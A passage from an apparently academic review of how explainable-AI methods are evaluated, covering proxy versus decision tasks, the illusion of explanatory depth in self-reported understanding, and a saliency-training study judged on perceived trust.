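A more fundamental objection is that predicting a model may have little to do with using one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task, in which people predict what an AI will decide, with a task in which people make the decisions themselves with the AI's help. Rong and colleagues report that results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task, and that participants trusted different explanations in the two tasks. The explanations were rules and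 examples, so the experiment does not show whether the same is true of feature attributions.

This objection means that better prediction need not improve decisions, and that attributions that fail a simulation test might still help someone decide. But there is little evidence that such attributions do help. In Müller's review, benefits were less common when people classified images themselves than when they predicted the model's output, and attributions did not improve decisions in the study by Chen and colleagues. The objection also matters less when the goal is prediction. An engineer who wants to know where a classifier will fail, or someone trying to get a fake review past it, needs to predict or manipulate the model.

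Asking people whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing them. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with SHAP explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They drew on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to believe they understand a complicated system better than they do. According to Rong and colleagues, participants consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding after they had to apply it.

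The illusion helps explain why null results are surprising, though it doesn't cause them. People who look at a clear heatmap feel that it has shown them something, and they will report that feeling on a questionnaire completed at that moment. They may then fail to predict the model's next output, but researchers who rely on the questionnaire would not find this out.

Some recent work still uses perceived quality as its evidence that attributions help people. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) changes how networks are trained so that their heatmaps highlight fewer pixels and are more stable. It reports that 65 participants perceived the new heatmaps as more sufficient and trustworthy, but this doesn't show whether they could predict the networks any better. The new training also reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNette, a dataset of ordinary photographs,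 from 96.3 to 66.6 per cent, so anyone predicting its outputs would have to anticipate errors on about a third of the pictures.
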